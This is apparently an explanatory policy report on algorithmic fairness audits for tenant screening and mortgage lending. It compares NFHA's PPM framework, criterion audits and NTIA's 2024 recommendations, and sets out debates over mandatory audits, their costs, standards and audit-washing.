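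Even a good audit produces only recommendations unless a law makes them binding. At the lenders that Black and colleagues studied, executives could overrule the fair lending team and keep the original model if they thought the alternative cost too much. Engler noted that an audit explains how a system behaves overall but does little for someone who wants to know why they were rejected.

### Where does the data on race come from?

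Most of PPM's fairness checks depend on "available protected class data", and Akinwumi and colleagues don't explain how to get it. Federal law requires mortgage lenders to report applicants' race, so Samad and colleagues could use real records, though data on race were missing for almost 24% of people. Landlords don't have to report this, so a tenant-screening company may not have the data it needs to run the checks.

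Lenders often estimate race instead, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines what a surname suggests with where the person lives:

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

In an invented example, 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and Black people are four times as likely as White people to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so the estimated chance that the applicant is Black is 1.6 ÷ 2.2, or about 73%. BISG's estimates are probabilities, and errors in them can make a racial gap look larger or smaller than it is. Black and colleagues found that many lenders became comfortable with BISG after the CFPB published a paper on it. Tenant-screening companies would probably want similar reassurance before estimating anyone's race.

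Another problem is that PPM calls for fairness evidence throughout development but has no rules about who within the company may see it. Many lenders keep racial data away from the people who build their models, for fear of being accused of using race in decisions. Some also withhold the results of the bias tests. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers would be told only that they had to change the model, not what was wrong with it.

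### Is it the gold standard?

NFHA has used the phrase "gold standard" with varying confidence. In the paper, Akinwumi and colleagues wrote both that NFHA believed PPM was the gold standard and that it hoped PPM would become one. In its press release, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2022) said without qualification that PPM "establishes the gold standard".

There is little evidence of PPM's use. In its *Tech Equity Initiative Impact Statement* (2022), NFHA reported more than 300 downloads and said that Ohio's state government was using PPM to check its own systems. NFHA had also used it to audit a home valuation model and was auditing another model that guesses age and gender from images. A later profile of NFHA also named the Urban Institute, a research organisation, as a user. Neither Ohio nor the Urban Institute appears to have published an account of its use. NFHA's *Research* page,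 which lists its AI lab's work up to June 2026, includes PPM but no completed PPM audit.

Early outside praise for PPM was vague. National Mortgage News reported in *A.I. decisioning audit structure launched by housing group* that VantageScore, a credit-scoring company, supported "initiatives like this". VantageScore used the same statement to promote its own approach to scoring. No independent evaluation seems to have compared PPM with another audit method or tested whether models become fairer after a PPM audit, so the label "gold standard" is still an aspiration.

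The criterion audit is a useful comparison because it concentrates on what PPM leaves out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an independent outside check of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be public, the auditors must be trained and accredited, and at least some of the results must be published. The company submits documents, and the auditor verifies them and reports whether the system met each criterion. The researchers all work for a company that sells these audits, and they disclosed this commercial interest.

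They applied it to New York City's law on automated hiring tools, using fourteen criteria for statistical analysis, governance and risk assessment. Eightfold AI, a hiring-software company, publishes its results on its *Responsible AI* page, which shows passes for governance and risk assessment and a lowest observed ratio of 0.939. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* is another published example. There is no comparable public record for PPM.

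The New York criteria require a company to calculate and disclose its impact ratios, but they set no minimum and don't require a search for a fairer model. The invented screening tool could therefore pass with a ratio of 0.70 if it were a hiring tool. PPM is better suited to housing law in this respect, because its auditor would ask about the alternative with a ratio of 0.86.

The New York law doesn't require a tool to pass its audit. Later studies cited by Black and colleagues looked for weaknesses that might explain why the law has had so little effect. Lam and colleagues also warned of opinion shopping, in which companies choose the auditor most likely to approve their system. A law that simply required a PPM audit would be at least as vulnerable, since PPM doesn't require the auditor to be independent and leaves more to the auditor's judgement.

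## How did NTIA's 2024 report treat calls for mandatory audits?

NTIA published its report on 27 March 2024 and supported compulsory audits, with reservations. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems "as needed". But it didn't decide which housing or lending systems would count as high-risk, make a particular agency responsible or set a date. It also had no power to order an audit itself.

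### How firm was the recommendation?

NTIA supported mandatory audits more firmly in the report's chapter on evaluations than in its summary of the comments. In the summary, it said that companies should assess their own systems, that outsiders should evaluate some of them too, and that legal requirements "may also be necessary". In the chapter, it called audits "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model" and recommended requiring them for designated high-risk systems, "regulatory authority permitting".

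The report formally recommends that agencies use existing or new powers to "require as needed" independent evaluations and regulatory inspections. Goodman found strong arguments for mandatory audits but doubted that it was yet feasible to require them for every high-risk system, because the auditing field was immature. Agencies might therefore have to delay the requirements. Goodman also expected requirements to help the field mature, presumably by creating work for auditors.

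The 2024 report gave tenant-screening companies no new duties. Under its qualifications, someone would first have to designate a tenant-screening score as high-risk. An agency would then need the legal power to demand an audit, which Congress would have to grant if the agency lacked it. Even an agency with that power could decide that no audit was needed.

NTIA defined high-risk systems as those likely to harm people's rights or safety, judged in the setting where they are used. Goodman admitted that listing such systems is difficult without knowing the setting, and pointed to draft guidance from the White House budget office as a promising model. That guidance presumed that certain categories of system affect rights or safety and allowed exemptions, but it was written for federal agencies. A score that helps decide who gets a home is an obvious candidate for such a list, but NTIA did not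 classify tenant screening either way.

"Independent evaluation" is also broader than "audit" and includes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. An agency could follow the recommendation by requiring some red-teaming, without asking whether a lender had looked for a less discriminatory model.

The fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued the same day said that agencies "should require independent audits" of high-risk systems. It left out the report's qualifier "as needed," which made the recommendation seem firmer than it was.

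Other recommendations could also have led to audits. NTIA wanted the government to require its suppliers, contractors and grantees to adopt sound assurance practices, which is close to what NFHA asked of federal buyers in 2026. It also proposed guidelines for auditors and a national registry of audits that companies could disclose. It favoured sector-specific rules, with a central body to supply expertise and common minimum standards. Under that arrangement, existing housing and credit regulators would probably have had to write any audit rule for tenant screening or mortgages.

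### Did NTIA cite NFHA?

Neither NFHA nor PPM appears anywhere in the report, including its 400 notes. According to Goodman, an NTIA employee read every comment, so the omission doesn't mean that NTIA overlooked NFHA's. But the comment had no visible influence on the recommendations. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights appears in a note on including more people in the writing of technical standards.

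Housing gets little attention in the report. Goodman named it as one of the fields whose own laws and norms determine what counts as problematic discrimination, and cited a Fair Housing Act settlement that required Facebook to change how it delivers adverts. In discussing privacy, Goodman observed that testing a system for discriminatory loan recommendations might require applicants' personal data.

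NTIA said that "many" commenters wanted mandatory accountability measures and that others preferred voluntary ones, but it gave no count for either side. The supporters it listed wanted different measures. The AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, asked for mandatory audits. The AI company Anthropic wanted mandatory adversarial testing before release. The accounting firm PwC wanted companies to disclose either an outside assurance report or the fact that they had done no accountability work, so a company could comply without an audit.

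### How NTIA's audit compares with PPM

Goodman listed five things that an audit should examine, and each has some counterpart in PPM.

| NTIA's element | Nearest part of PPM | Where one is more specific |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: is the system fit for its intended, likely or actual use, and does it perform as claimed? | Purpose; outcome assessment | PPM allows for the finding that nobody should build the system |
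| Risk levels: has the system reduced risks enough for everyone it affects? | Model and outcome assessments | PPM asks for evidence that the model is the least discriminatory one that meets its objective |
| Data quality: are the data's origin, relevance, breadth and governance adequate? | Data assessment | PPM asks for reports on imbalance and missing data |
| Process controls: does the company consult people, review the system and fix new risks? | Team checks; Monitoring | NTIA asks for an internal reviewer with real authority who did not work on the system |
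| Communication: are there adequate records, disclosures and explanations? | Documentation; explanations of predictions | NTIA asks for plain-language disclosure and contributions to a database of incidents |

The overlap doesn't show that NTIA borrowed from NFHA. Goodman linked most of the elements to the playbook for NIST's risk management framework, and PPM had drawn on an earlier NIST draft. Anyone designing an audit would probably also ask about data and monitoring.

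NTIA was stricter than PPM about who can conduct an audit. It reserved the word "audit" for independent evaluations, so a developer that applied PPM to its own model would have carried out only a self-assessment. But none of NTIA's five elements explicitly requires a search for a fairer model, which makes PPM stricter about discrimination.

Like PPM, NTIA's list has no pass mark. An auditor using it would decide whether a tool had reduced risks "to a sufficient degree", based on their own judgement or a suitable benchmark. The invented screening tool from the PPM example had an adverse impact ratio of 0.70, and the company had an alternative with a ratio of 0.86. One auditor might fail the tool, and another might pass it without hearing about the alternative.

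NTIA also accepted a narrower kind of audit that only checks a company's claims. If the company claimed only that its score predicted missed rent, the tool could pass such an audit however large its racial gap. Goodman saw practical advantages in checking claims, because the answer is more likely to be a clear yes or no and consumer protection law already penalises false advertising. But in the recommendations, Goodman wrote that an audit should apply substantive criteria regardless of what the company has claimed. An agency writing a housing rule would have to require such criteria, or companies could pass by claiming very little.

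### Are the standards ready?

The most common objection to mandatory audits was that auditors had no agreed standards to apply. The HR Policy Association, an employers' group, said there were no mature, accepted standards for evaluating bias in AI and opposed third-party audits in employment for now. TechNet, a technology industry group, called a mandate premature. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers, said third-party audits were an immature way to detect or reduce bias.

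Goodman accepted much of this. International standards bodies usually take about three years to publish a standard, and access to the standards commenters cited would have cost more than $1,700. Goodman proposed phasing in the requirements and, until standards exist, making auditors disclose their methods so that others can check them. Government can also test systems itself. NIST has tested commercial facial recognition software since 2002 and has found differences in accuracy by race and gender.

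Waiting for technical standards would not settle the hardest question, which is how much variation between racial groups is acceptable. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that a standard for auditing bias may have to include such a limit. Setting that limit is a policy decision, and Goodman noted that technical bodies hesitate to make such decisions and may not be equipped to, so legislators or regulators would have to make them.

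The objection is also weaker for mortgage lenders, because they already measure racial disparities. Tenant-screening companies often lack the data to do this and would find an immediate mandate harder to meet.

### Who would pay, and how much?

The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group, which favoured mandatory accountability measures for highly capable systems, replied that audits cost little compared with developing the technology, and even less compared with its effects. Another commenter, Protofect, said that costs vary widely with the size of the company and the complexity of its data, and that tiered audits could reduce them.

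Both the Chamber and the Working Group could be right, because they were measuring different things. An audit is a small part of a large language model's budget but might cost more than building a simple screening score. It would also cost smaller vendors more per applicant. If an audit cost $300,000, a company that screened three million applicants would pay 10 cents for each, and one that screened 20,000 would pay $15. A uniform mandate could therefore favour the largest vendors.

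Goodman concluded that the costs were manageable and collected suggestions for lowering them. Auditors could share standard modules instead of designing each audit from scratch, and build on checks companies already do. Companies could also let auditors run specific queries on their data without handing all of it over. NTIA did not estimate how much these measures would save.

A related worry was that audits would expose trade secrets and personal data. Goodman replied that a researcher may need only a system's inputs and outputs, not the model's workings, to find out whether it has produced discriminatory outcomes. In housing, that would be enough to calculate an adverse impact ratio if the records included race, but for PPM's search for a less discriminatory alternative, the auditor would also need to know what other models the company could have built.

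### Would companies just go through the motions?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted more regulation. They feared that audits would become box-ticking or "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its system look better than it is. Goodman and Julia Trehu coined that term in a 2023 law review article. Mozilla told NTIA that audits are reliable only when auditors have enough independence and access. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that companies may avoid hiring rigorous auditors.

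Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, went further and argued that regulation built mainly on audits tends to strengthen the largest companies, overburden small ones and make it harder for regulators to enforce the law. They wanted to require companies to prove that their products are not harmful.

The remedies NTIA considered come largely from financial auditing. They include professional certification, rules against conflicts of interest and legal liability for false assurance. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, takes account of other services an auditor has provided to the same company in the previous 12 months. NTIA also wanted federal agencies to be able to do their own evaluations as a check on private auditors. But strict independence rules reduce the number of eligible auditors, at least at first, and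 so may raise the price of audits.

Audit-washing is a good reason to reject a weak mandate, but not to leave audits voluntary. A company that can choose whether to be audited can also choose an easy audit and publish the result only if it's good.

### Would impact assessments be enough?

BSA, the software industry's trade group, proposed a compromise in which the law would require developers and users of high-risk AI to write internal impact assessments but not to get independent audits. BSA argued that without common standards, audits would vary significantly in quality. It also opposed making companies publish their assessments because, it said, they would then look less hard for problems.

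Goodman agreed that internal assessments have advantages, since a company's own staff have the best access to the system and the methods were more developed than those for outside audits. But Goodman thought internal assessments were unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves leniently. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, was blunter, calling it "a clear conflict of interest" for developers to certify their own software. NTIA wanted both internal and outside assessments, with the internal one as the starting point for the outside one.

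An unpublished assessment would be of little immediate use to a rejected renter. It could still matter later, because a regulator or court might obtain it and see whether the company knew about a racial gap. Requiring assessments would be better than having no record, and a legislature could pass that requirement sooner than an audit mandate. But the company would decide what to test and how to describe the results.

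Goodman also expected better disclosure and evaluation to help people decide whether to sue. The Center for Democracy & Technology had told NTIA that plaintiffs may lack the information even to establish an initial case. A confidential audit would not help with this, because plaintiffs could not see the results.

### Criticism from supporters of voluntary rules

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, criticised the report on the day it came out. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar, the center's senior policy analyst, said that NTIA's focus on regulation would not help the United States lead the world in adopting AI. Omaar wanted policies that encourage businesses to hire engineers and developers instead of "more auditors and lawyers", and called voluntary frameworks more adaptable and effective.

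The concern about staff is reasonable, particularly for a small company that would have to pay for an audit before it could sell anything. But Omaar's short statement included no evidence that voluntary frameworks work better. NTIA had argued the opposite, that robust evaluation could help AI development. The interviews by Black and colleagues also count against Omaar's view in lending, since they suggest that much of the effective fairness testing there depended on pressure from regulators.

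The Center had earlier told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organisations that use algorithms, because those organisations make the most important decisions about how the algorithms affect society. In tenant screening, that would put the main burden on landlords. A landlord with a few flats can hardly audit a vendor's score, and may see only a number or a recommendation. Goodman wanted both developers and users to be accountable, which suits tenant screening better.

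### What has happened since

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI. Goodman had presented the recommendations as a natural continuation of that order and counted on work under it to develop standards for audits. The revocation left the recommendations, which were never binding, in place but removed much of the federal programme around them.

NFHA was still asking Congress and regulators for independent audits in August 2026, which suggests that no federal agency had made them a general requirement in housing or lending. HUD and the CFPB, the agencies most likely to require them, had meanwhile retreated from disparate impact, and an agency that no longer pursues unintended racial gaps has little reason to make companies pay to have them measured.

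Colorado went further than the federal government by enacting a general AI law in 2024. The law covered systems that play a substantial part in important decisions, including those on housing and lending. As enacted, it required organisations using those systems to complete impact assessments but did not require independent audits, so it was closer to BSA's proposal than to NFHA's. In 2025 legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to 30 June 2026. It is unconfirmed whether the law took effect on that date, and in what form.
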